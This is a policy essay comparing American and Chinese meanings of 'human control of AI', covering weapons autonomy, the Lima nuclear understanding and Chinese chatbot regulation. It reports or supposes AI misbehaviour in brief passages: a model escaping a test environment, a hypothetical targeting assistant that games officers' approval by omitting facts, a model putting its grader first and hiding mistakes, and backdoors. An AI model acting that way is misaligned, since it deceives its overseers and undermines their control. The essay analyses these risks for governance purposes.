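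The proposed remedies are mainly ways to stop an AI system. A stop button helps only if someone knows when to press it, and it can't stop copies of a model on other people's computers. Chinese developers publish many of their models, and the framework acknowledges that defects in an open model can spread to everything built on it. In response, it says that assessment of such defects "should be strengthened", a response that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

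Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience is in China, although its drafters released an official English translation with it and an expert told China Daily that it aligned China further with international norms. Within four months of the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the framework sorts those risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious.

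The weight Beijing gives to loss of control is harder to judge because the framework covers nearly thirty risks. Control over politically sensitive content has so far driven China's binding AI rules, and Sheehan and Singer expect that to continue. They also read the framework as reflecting a fear that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". On that reading, the Communist Party has its own reasons to care about alignment, because censors would find it no easier than developers to steer a model that escapes control. The regulator's announcement, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, combines the two concerns in its aim of a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem.

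### Is this the American meaning?

American companies and research groups supplied most of the evidence above, and they publish on alignment far more openly than anyone else. An American diplomat who hears "human control of AI" may well think of their work first, but that work is a weaker guide to what the American government means by the phrase.

The US government's testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), focuses mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. These are largely dangers of misuse, whereas the mandate of South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a model that can hack computers for a criminal can also escape a test environment,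 as OpenAI found in July. But a test of how well a model hacks on request doesn't measure what it does unasked, which is the concern with misalignment.

Other American lawmakers have addressed loss of control more directly. California's Senate Bill 53 and a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal both require developers to assess and reduce the risk. Only the California bill has become law. In its dealings with China, the White House has seldom gone beyond its general 2023 phrase about advanced AI systems, and Trump plays down fears of losing control.

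The label "American" fits the laboratories better than the presidency, and it overlooks China's standards committee. Chinese leaders have at least used the general formula in public, though they have left the detail about circuit breakers to technical experts. In both countries, most people who write about systems escaping human direction build or test AI systems, while those who draft presidential statements use vaguer words.

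### The Bletchley wording

Both governments have accepted one explicit sentence on the subject. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China and the United States are both among the countries listed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). According to the declaration, substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It says these problems are hard to predict because people do not fully understand what the most capable models can do.

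That sentence is unusually clear for a diplomatic text. It separates misuse from unintended failures and ties "control" to alignment, so it cannot be mistaken for a promise about missiles or licences. The commitments attached to it are much weaker. The declaration gives developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about their plans, but it does not require anyone to be able to shut a model down.

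Scientists have kept using the wording more than diplomats have. The countries at Bletchley commissioned the series of reports that Bengio chairs, and the 2026 edition had an advisory panel with representatives from 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The report's chapter on loss of control develops the Bletchley sentence most fully. Governments can cite the chapter without being bound by it, because the experts had full discretion over what they wrote.

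Diplomats quickly moved away from the sentence. Neither government's account of the Woodside summit, two weeks after Bletchley, repeated it. In February 2025 China signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, but the United States refused. By then Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima on the narrower sentence about nuclear weapons.

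## Human control as a person's decision to use force

A weapon can work exactly as its makers intended without any person choosing whom it kills. Human control of the decision guards against this by requiring a person to make the choice to use force, however reliable the machine is. Diplomats have debated this kind of control for more than a decade. The United States and China have each written detailed texts on it, and in Lima they agreed on one sentence about it.

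### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose an air-defence battery protects a harbour. Its radar detects an object 40 kilometres away and closing fast. Software compares the object's speed, height and radio signals with stored profiles and identifies it as a hostile missile. A person or the software then decides whether to shoot, and the launcher fires if the answer is yes. Engineers call this sequence a loop, and they describe a weapon by the person's position relative to it.

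With a human in the loop, the battery identifies the object and then waits. An officer studies the screen, perhaps calls the civilian air traffic controllers, and decides whether to fire.

With a human on the loop, the battery fires automatically unless the officer cancels. A warning appears on the screen 15 seconds before the battery fires.

When the human is out of the loop, an officer switches the battery on and tells it which area to defend. After that, the battery selects its own targets, and nobody can cancel a particular shot. People still make choices that matter, such as where to put the battery and when to turn it on.

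The quickest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the officer faints.

| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's part | Approves each shot | Watches and can cancel | Sets the limits and switches the battery on |
| If the officer faints | The battery holds its fire | The battery fires | The battery fires |
| Nearest Pentagon term | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Autonomous weapon system |

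Many real weapons can switch between these modes, and the labels don't describe the quality of the person's choice. An officer who can cancel an attack, and has ten minutes and a second radar to check it, may have more control than one who must approve every shot at a glance. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that The Guardian cited media investigations according to which the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If that third-hand figure is right, one officer handling every decision and a hundred officers sharing them would both count as having a human in the loop, but the single officer would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, while the hundred would have six minutes.

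### The Pentagon's directive

The main American text is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require anyone to approve individual shots. The harbour battery could comply with no human in the loop, provided the officer who switched it on understood what it would do and where.

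The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself, but it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but all tanks of one model do not count as a group. So a missile that an operator sends against one column of tanks is semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, though the two might look identical from the ground.

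Autonomous weapons generally need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before it goes into service, the officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. They verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request input from an operator. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. Before the second approval, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If its algorithms change substantially, the approval process starts again.

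Weapons exempt from this review include semi-autonomous weapons and a battery like the one in the harbour, if an operator supervises it, it defends a site with people on it, and it shoots at objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons. It binds only the Defense Department, and Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out that the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, does not have to follow it.

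Officials presented the 2023 version of the directive as a modest change. One told the US Department of Defense's news service that it was "a clarification, not a major change". CNAS (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, stressed that the sentence on human judgment had stayed the same, and called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to this continuity because the new text had missed the chance to clear up an ambiguity from 2012. The complaint is fair as far as the wording goes, since the directive specifies who must approve a weapon and what they must look at, but not how much judgment is enough.

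Much of the directive is about control of the system itself. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Testers have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed. This language comes closer to describing misalignment than anything a US president has agreed with Xi, and it has been in a public American document since January 2023.

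### Why Washington prefers "judgment"

At the UN, many governments and campaigners favour a different phrase, "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 put into circulation in 2013. American diplomats have resisted it. "Control" could mean that someone must be able to steer or stop a weapon throughout its flight, and many ordinary homing missiles would fail that standard. In 2018 the United States argued at the UN talks that the goal should be machines that carry out commanders' intentions. On this view, the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the setting, so a gun that shoots down incoming missiles needs less of it than a weapon used to attack a town.

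American diplomats defended their wording about decisions partly by appealing to control of the system. That is a slightly different subject, because whether a machine carries out its commander's intentions is a question of alignment, and a weapon could do so perfectly with no human in the loop.

They also contend that autonomy can spare civilians. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that archives the talks, lists an American paper from 2018 on the "humanitarian benefits" of such technology. A munition that disarms itself when it loses its target is a simple example. The case is stronger for narrow functions like this than for weapons that choose their own targets, where the benefit depends on how well the software distinguishes soldiers from farmers.

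Another concern is that a new phrase in an agreed text might become a new legal test. According to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Washington largely favours leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict. Other governments share the concern. A UN transcript records Turkey's delegate insisting that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and don't require constant direct control of a weapon.

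Critics see a simpler motive, that a country with advanced AI weapons wants the freedom to build them. Both explanations could be true. Neither "appropriate" nor "meaningful" has a fixed definition, but "control" suggests at least that somebody can intervene, while a commander can exercise "judgment" entirely in advance.

The American directive may soon change. In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, Xinhua reported, citing the Washington Post. By late September the government had not published a new version. Trump also told the military in June to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In the dispute over definitions that followed, Tan (2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*) complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous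 weapons" means and proposed an update rather than a rewrite. The Pentagon has also set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in the autumn (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

If officials want to move faster, they seem more likely to cut the two rounds of senior approval than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." The phrase slows nobody down, so they could keep it word for word while removing the procedure that gives it some practical effect.

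### China's five tests

China has called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons but has defined them so narrowly that few, if any, would qualify. In April 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) counted it among 26 states that supported a ban. Chinese diplomats explained that they meant a ban on use, which would leave countries free to develop the weapons. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, noted that the position paper China had submitted a few days earlier did not ask for a ban and described the weapons "very narrowly, with many exclusions".

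That paper lists five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. China (2022), a later working paper for the UN talks, repeats them as the characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon. One objection is that hardly any real weapon has all five. The table tests this against an old-fashioned anti-personnel mine and a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, a type that several armies already own.

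| Characteristic | What China means by it | Old landmine | Radar-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal charge, and the means to deliver it | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Yes | Arguably, after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Once started, nobody can stop it | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets | Yes | No, it looks for radars |
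| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No |

The mine comes closest to meeting all the tests, and fails only because it cannot learn. The drone is much nearer to what worries the campaigners, but it fails at least two of the tests. An engineer could take almost any weapon off the list by adding an off switch, even one nobody would have time to use.

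The objection therefore holds for weapons that exist today. The law of armed conflict strengthens the objection, because it already forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. A weapon that met the fourth test would already be unlawful, so a ban confined to weapons that meet all five tests would add very little. The 2022 paper introduces its list with "include but not limited to", but it proposes action against weapons with all five characteristics. On that reading, adding a characteristic would narrow the ban further rather than extend it to more weapons.

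*China's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, an online post, quotes researchers who interviewed Chinese delegates to the talks. The researchers considered the threshold "extremely high", but the delegates did not think it narrow, because technology was moving so fast that weapons with no human involvement might soon exist. The 2022 paper suggests following the precedent of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which governments agreed in 1995, before such lasers had become common on battlefields. The analogy is limited because armies could plausibly want blinding lasers, whereas it is hard to imagine a general ordering a weapon that kills everyone and can't be switched off.

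The 2022 paper also describes acceptable weapons, which may be highly autonomous if they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the law. They should also be "secure, reliable, manageable", and "manageable" probably translates *kekong*. A weapon with a human on the loop, or even out of it, could meet that description, so Beijing, like the Pentagon, does not require a person to approve each shot.

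Two of the five tests in the official Chinese paper on weapons have little to do with who decides to use force. They are that nobody can stop the weapon and that it learns to do things its makers did not expect, which together describe a loss of control over the system. Like the Pentagon's directive, China's papers start from a person's decision but end up also requiring the machine to behave as intended.

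China's more recent language is blander. China (2025), a separate paper for the same UN convention, calls for military AI to be "people centered", to comply with humanitarian law and to keep collateral casualties low, all of which the Pentagon could endorse. Meanwhile, at a parade in 2025, China's armed forces showed drones designed to fly autonomously alongside fighter jets, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2026.

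### The UN talks after Geneva

These papers all contribute to one negotiation under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. For several years, a group of government experts has been drafting possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons.

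In its December 2025 draft (CCW GGE, 2025), the group told states not to make or acquire such weapons if they could not use them lawfully, and it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and "context-appropriate" resembles the directive's "appropriate". Each side could find its own position in the phrase, and Turkey's statement shows how little a government could take it to mean.

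The sentences around the phrase mattered more. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January that the drafters had deleted a requirement for the weapons' effects to be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for them. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will do has little control over it, even if the text calls for human control.

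The September session went further. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats removed a series of safeguards, the Washington Post reported from documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the deletions included requirements for humans to review targets selected by AI and for systems to work predictably and reliably. Xinhua's summary adds that this happened in a closed meeting, with the UN cameras off, and that the two countries had each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations. Small delegations could not keep up with the edits.

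Several of the deleted clauses resemble what Directive 3000.09 already requires of US weapons, as the Post also noted. The United States therefore seems to object less to the practice itself than to being obligated to other countries to follow it. Xinhua covered the story in several paragraphs but did not mention China's own position.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted it to open negotiations on a binding protocol, and a clear majority of members backed some version of the idea. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but this detail is hard to find elsewhere. In the draft at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate,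 by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The members therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, spoke of a significant step forward in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Campaigners called the agreement a watered-down mandate. On substance, the campaigners have the stronger case, since either Washington or Moscow can still veto every later step.

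The two blocking powers, Russia and the United States, behaved differently. Bot Mutiny reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia had been filibustering while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. The Americans still refused a binding treaty, and proposed taking five years. China was among the states willing to have a new protocol. Beijing risked little by this, given its narrow definition of what a protocol should ban and the near-certainty that Russia would object. Still, China has publicly asked for more international law on autonomous weapons than the United States will accept.

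### From Woodside to Lima

The only sentence both governments have agreed on covers a much narrower subject. Shortly before the Woodside summit in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads. At the summit, they announced only that their governments would hold talks on AI.

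Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University had brought experts together for unofficial talks on AI and national security. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit those talks with helping to make possible the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. They describe the Geneva meeting as focused on military uses of AI, but the participants seem to have had other priorities. According to News Times, the Americans wanted to discuss the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese wanted to discuss American export controls. Officials had billed the meeting as the first of several, but no second one took place.

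The United States had meanwhile been asking for a narrower commitment. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar promises, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout, the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". There was no joint statement, but Beijing published the same understanding in its own account, using *kongzhi* for "control". In the next sentence of the White House readout, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". This echoes the "prudent and responsible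 attitude" of China's 2023 initiative, so each side seems to have contributed a phrase, with the American one more precise.

The agreement was possible because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader had to give anything up, since neither wanted to share that decision with a computer. The sentence did not affect chips or export controls. The two sides also did not need to agree on what AI is or how it might fail, because both already understood what it means to decide to launch a missile. Defining AI and its failures had proved difficult even for specialists. In the article that News Times reprinted, Kyle Chan of Brookings said the Brookings and Tsinghua participants could not agree on a meaning for "loss of control" when they wrote a glossary.

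The two leaders' promise may have some value even if neither had considered doing what it rules out. In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if a first strike had killed the leadership. A small crew of duty officers was the last human step. Fear of such a strike makes automation tempting, and a state that had promised to resist it would at least face some political consequences for giving in.

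### What the Lima sentence leaves out

The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the American pledge of 2022 also covered "informing" it. An early-warning system, which tells leaders that missiles are on their way, could therefore run on AI without breaking the understanding. This gap is serious because a leader may have only minutes to respond to a warning. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and less from a submarine nearby. The Pentagon's reports on the Chinese armed forces have described a move towards launching on warning, before the incoming missiles land. Under that policy, the decision to launch depends largely on the warning.

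The promise doesn't cover targeting advice either. A program could rank the targets, predict how the enemy would respond to each option and recommend one, and the leader would still make the choice. The promise also leaves out conventional weapons. If an autonomous drone destroyed a radar that the other side relied on to detect nuclear attack, nobody would have broken the promise, but the other side might well think that a nuclear war had begun.

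Neither government defined what "human control" requires in a command post or offered any way to check for it, such as inspections or an exchange of procedures.

Little followed. AI Safety in China judged that the Geneva meeting had led to the Lima understanding, but reported in May 2026 that the two sides had not formally discussed AI risks since. News Times found no further details on the nuclear promise. Mistrust was part of the reason. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who favours talks, said in the News Times article that many Chinese security scholars saw American interest in AI safety as a trap to slow China down, and cited Trump's loosening of AI rules at home as proof.

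Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has nonetheless proposed a next step, which is to extend the Lima understanding to Britain, France and Russia and add operational rules for assessing and controlling risk, according to AI Safety in China. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic and wants agreed red lines inside those systems. That seems the right place to start, because the danger lies in the parts of the system that the Lima understanding does not mention. In November 2026, Bessent announced an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, Reuters reported. It broadened the commitment but added no detail.

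### When the machine supplies the facts

All these texts assume that the person who decides knows what is going on. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket engines. A person made the decision, but it was just as important that he had a reason to doubt the system and a second source to check it against.

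In March 2003, the software of an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile. The crew had about a minute to act. They fired, killing both airmen. A person made the decision to shoot, but based it on false information.

Those were malfunctions, but misalignment would be worse because the errors need not be random. Suppose an army trains a targeting assistant and scores it by how often officers approve its proposals. The assistant can raise its score by finding better targets or by making weak targets look strong, for instance by leaving the school next door out of the summary or sending doubtful cases at the end of a long shift. Training rewards both methods equally. The officer stays in the loop, reads a tidy summary and approves it, and the officer's superiors see the approval rate as evidence that the system works.

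The example is invented. The documented cases of misalignment come mostly from software companies and laboratories, and outsiders can't say how likely misalignment would be in a military system. But nothing in the arrangement would expose it, since a second officer reading the same summary would approve the same target. Petrov's computer could only report missiles. A modern assistant can also answer questions about its own warning, but a misaligned one would give whatever answers had earned approval in training.

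Independent information helps much more than another person's approval. An officer could consult a different sensor, check raw images for a random sample of targets, or have a separate team search for what the AI assistant left out. These checks take time that a commander aiming for a thousand decisions an hour does not have, and a president with ten minutes has even less.

The existing rules pay least attention to systems that advise a person who then decides whether to fire. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that proposes targets for an operator to choose from is semi-autonomous, so it does not need the senior review, though the general duties to test it and make its technology auditable still apply. A program that only advises, and is not part of any weapon, arguably falls outside the directive. It also could not meet China's test of autonomy, because a person intervenes before anything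 fires. Human Rights Watch wanted the words "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" restored to the UN draft. They would have helped, because they describe what the machine must be like for the person's judgment to count.

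## Human control as government regulation

States control AI through the companies that sell it, and China has built a detailed system for doing this with chatbots. In the United States, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable models, while the federal government mostly leaves companies alone unless it buys from them.

### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

Seven government bodies issued China's main chatbot rules in July 2023, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives them in English. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. For example, the rules would not apply to a Hangzhou company's general-purpose chatbot while it was in development and only the company's own staff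 used it.

The company starts with its training data, which the 2023 measures require it to get from lawful sources. A national standard in force since November 2025, translated by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), adds numerical limits. Before collecting text from a website, the company must check a sample, and if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not collect from the site. It must repeat the check after collection, and if it uses foreign data, it must mix in domestic data.

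An appendix lists 31 types of risk, starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Others include discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and breaches of privacy. The company must write test questions for all 31 types and update them every month. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

| What the test checks | Questions the company prepares | Questions drawn for the test | Pass mark |
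|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for checking by hand and 1,000 for checking by software | At least 90% of answers are clean |
| Refusal of forbidden questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | The chatbot refuses at least 95% |
| Willingness to answer permitted questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | The chatbot refuses no more than 5% |

A chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail the last test. The test's questions have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so the company has to teach the chatbot to give acceptable answers as well as to refuse. The question bank is also weighted towards politics. Each of the eight risks under "socialist core values" needs at least 50 questions, while a risk such as invasion of privacy needs only 20.

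Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, lists the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. But the standard's introduction says it supports the official filing and testing of chatbots, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk.

The 2023 measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the result "dual filing". The company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and separately files the chatbot service with the CAC's provincial office.

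A chatbot cannot legally launch in China without "filing". The research group China Media Project calls the process laborious and says it mainly tests whether a model is likely to violate the party's core socialist values. In July 2024 the Financial Times, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, reported that officials were also running batches of questions, many of them politically sensitive, through models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. Woo, of the Wall Street Journal, reported that specialised agencies had emerged to help companies pass.

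By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing and another 481 applications had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. A small company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app locally. A live chatbot must display its model's name and its filing or registration number.

The company's duties continue after launch. Since 1 September 2025, a mandatory standard has required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's data. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) describes labelling as a main reason for stricter enforcement this year. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC has punished the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations.

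If the Hangzhou chatbot produces illegal content, the company has to stop it, retrain the model and report the incident. Inspectors can ask the company to explain its training data and algorithms, and regulators can order it to suspend the service. The standard also calls for the company to suspend service to users who keep entering forbidden material. If a foreign chatbot breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

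### What China added in 2025 and 2026

Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The article creates no new test for the Hangzhou company, but the 2023 measures are based partly on the Cybersecurity Law and use its penalties.

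The party's press has drawn this connection. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates an article by Professor Zou Zugeng from Guangming Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper for intellectuals. The article's title presents cybersecurity law as the way to keep AI development sound. Qiushi, the party's ideological journal, reprinted the article.

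A second set of rules would apply if the company gave its chatbot a personality and sold it as a friend. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises these rules, which took effect on 15 July. Companies have to submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. App stores have to check a companion's paperwork before listing it.

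The companion rules repeat the political prohibitions and add "historical nihilism", the party's term for versions of history that undermine its own. They also require some limited control of the system itself. When a user asks to leave, the companion must stop promptly, without trying to keep them talking. A companion trained to maximise time spent talking could easily break this rule. The fines are low, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also shut the service down.

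China still has no single national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in early November. The government's planning agency had just announced that it would speed up work on one.

### What Xi told the Politburo

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's leading officials, held a study session on "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, their first on the subject since 2018. Xinhua's summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), deals mostly with chips, data, talent and industry. Towards the end, Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges". He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, application standards and ethical criteria, and to build systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. These measures were meant to ensure "the safety,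 reliability, and controllability of AI".

In that passage, Xi describes government as making AI controllable and does not mention developers or users. China's 2023 initiative, written for foreign readers, had given developers the task of keeping AI under human control. A Chinese ministry would therefore read the April remarks as an instruction to regulate.

Xi's April remarks do not settle what the regulation is for. An emergency response system would suit accidents involving powerful AI at least as well as chatbots that insult the party. When the CAC published its policy on AI agents in May 2026, an official listed the risks of agents as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control" (*xingwei shikong*, 行为失控), as translated in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The official then quoted Xi's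 remarks as part of the policy's background. At least one regulator has therefore read the remarks as covering AI systems that misbehave.

Xi also sees AI as a tool of supervision. In November 2025 the Politburo held a session on governing the internet. CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concludes from the official summary that Xi still worries about controlling online discussion, but sees AI as more of a help to the party than a threat.

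### Controlling what a model says

Governments can influence a model's politics with fairly little training data. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen little or no Chinese state media in training. Researchers trained it further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted Chinese news. Its answers were then more favorable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, the model described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

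The effect also shows up in commercial products. A study in *PNAS Nexus* found that Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately (Desmarais, 2026, *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*).

This is a limited kind of alignment, because the developer intends the chatbot to satisfy the censor and, on familiar questions, it does. That is little evidence of how the same model would behave with a browser and a payment card. The Chinese standard lists 31 risks, but none is that a system goes beyond its instructions or resists being switched off. The standard does require companies to check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and to keep the computers that train a model separate from those that serve the public. Both measures help with control of the system, but the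 standard sets no pass mark for either.

The 90% pass mark also suits conversation better than action. If faults were independent, an agent that behaved acceptably on 90% of steps would complete a ten-step task without a fault only about one time in three.

Testing is also weaker when a company, with an agency's help, trains a model on its own question bank, because the model learns which answers the state examiner prefers. The model may come to put its grader's preferences first, as late snapshots of OpenAI's o3 did. It could learn to give the approved answer on Taiwan and still hide its mistakes from its developer.

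The 2023 measures also apply only once a company offers a service to the public, which is too late to catch some of the most worrying behaviour. OpenAI found several of its misalignment incidents during training or in its own internal work. The measures would not cover similar incidents at a Chinese company.

### Chinese rules that look for loss of control

Since the spring of 2026, rules on the ethics of AI research have partly closed that gap. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates them in full. The rules apply to research and development that may pose ethical risks, whether or not a product reaches the public. Companies and universities must set up ethics committees, and project leaders must submit their plans to them, including the algorithms and an emergency plan. Among other things, the committees consider whether users can "control, guide,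 and intervene in the basic operation" of the system. They can reject a project, or suspend one later if the risks change.

Some projects need a second review by outside experts, whom the government organises. These include systems that can influence public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. The list therefore combines state supervision with control of the system. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation of an earlier draft, also describes the reviews as protecting both human lives and the "Communist Party-led social order".

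The rules may exempt a product from expert review if it already goes through official filing and the filing covers ethical requirements. A chatbot could then avoid an expert review of its controllability by passing a process that mainly examines its political content. The effect of this exemption depends largely on how strictly the CAC applies the ethical requirements. The company's own committee conducts the first review.

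The May 2026 policy on agents covers system behavior in more detail. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a translation, the policy separates decisions that only the user may make, decisions for which an agent needs permission, and decisions it may make alone. The user always keeps the final say. If the Hangzhou chatbot could shop, for example, the company would have to decide whether the chatbot could choose a brand of rice by itself and whether it could spend the month's rent.

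The policy lists loss of operational control as a security risk. It calls for tools that can detect and block an agent's improper behaviour and recover from it. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may work, and they may require filing, testing and product recalls. All of these measures come from ordinary product regulation, and officials could use any of them to find and remove a misaligned agent.

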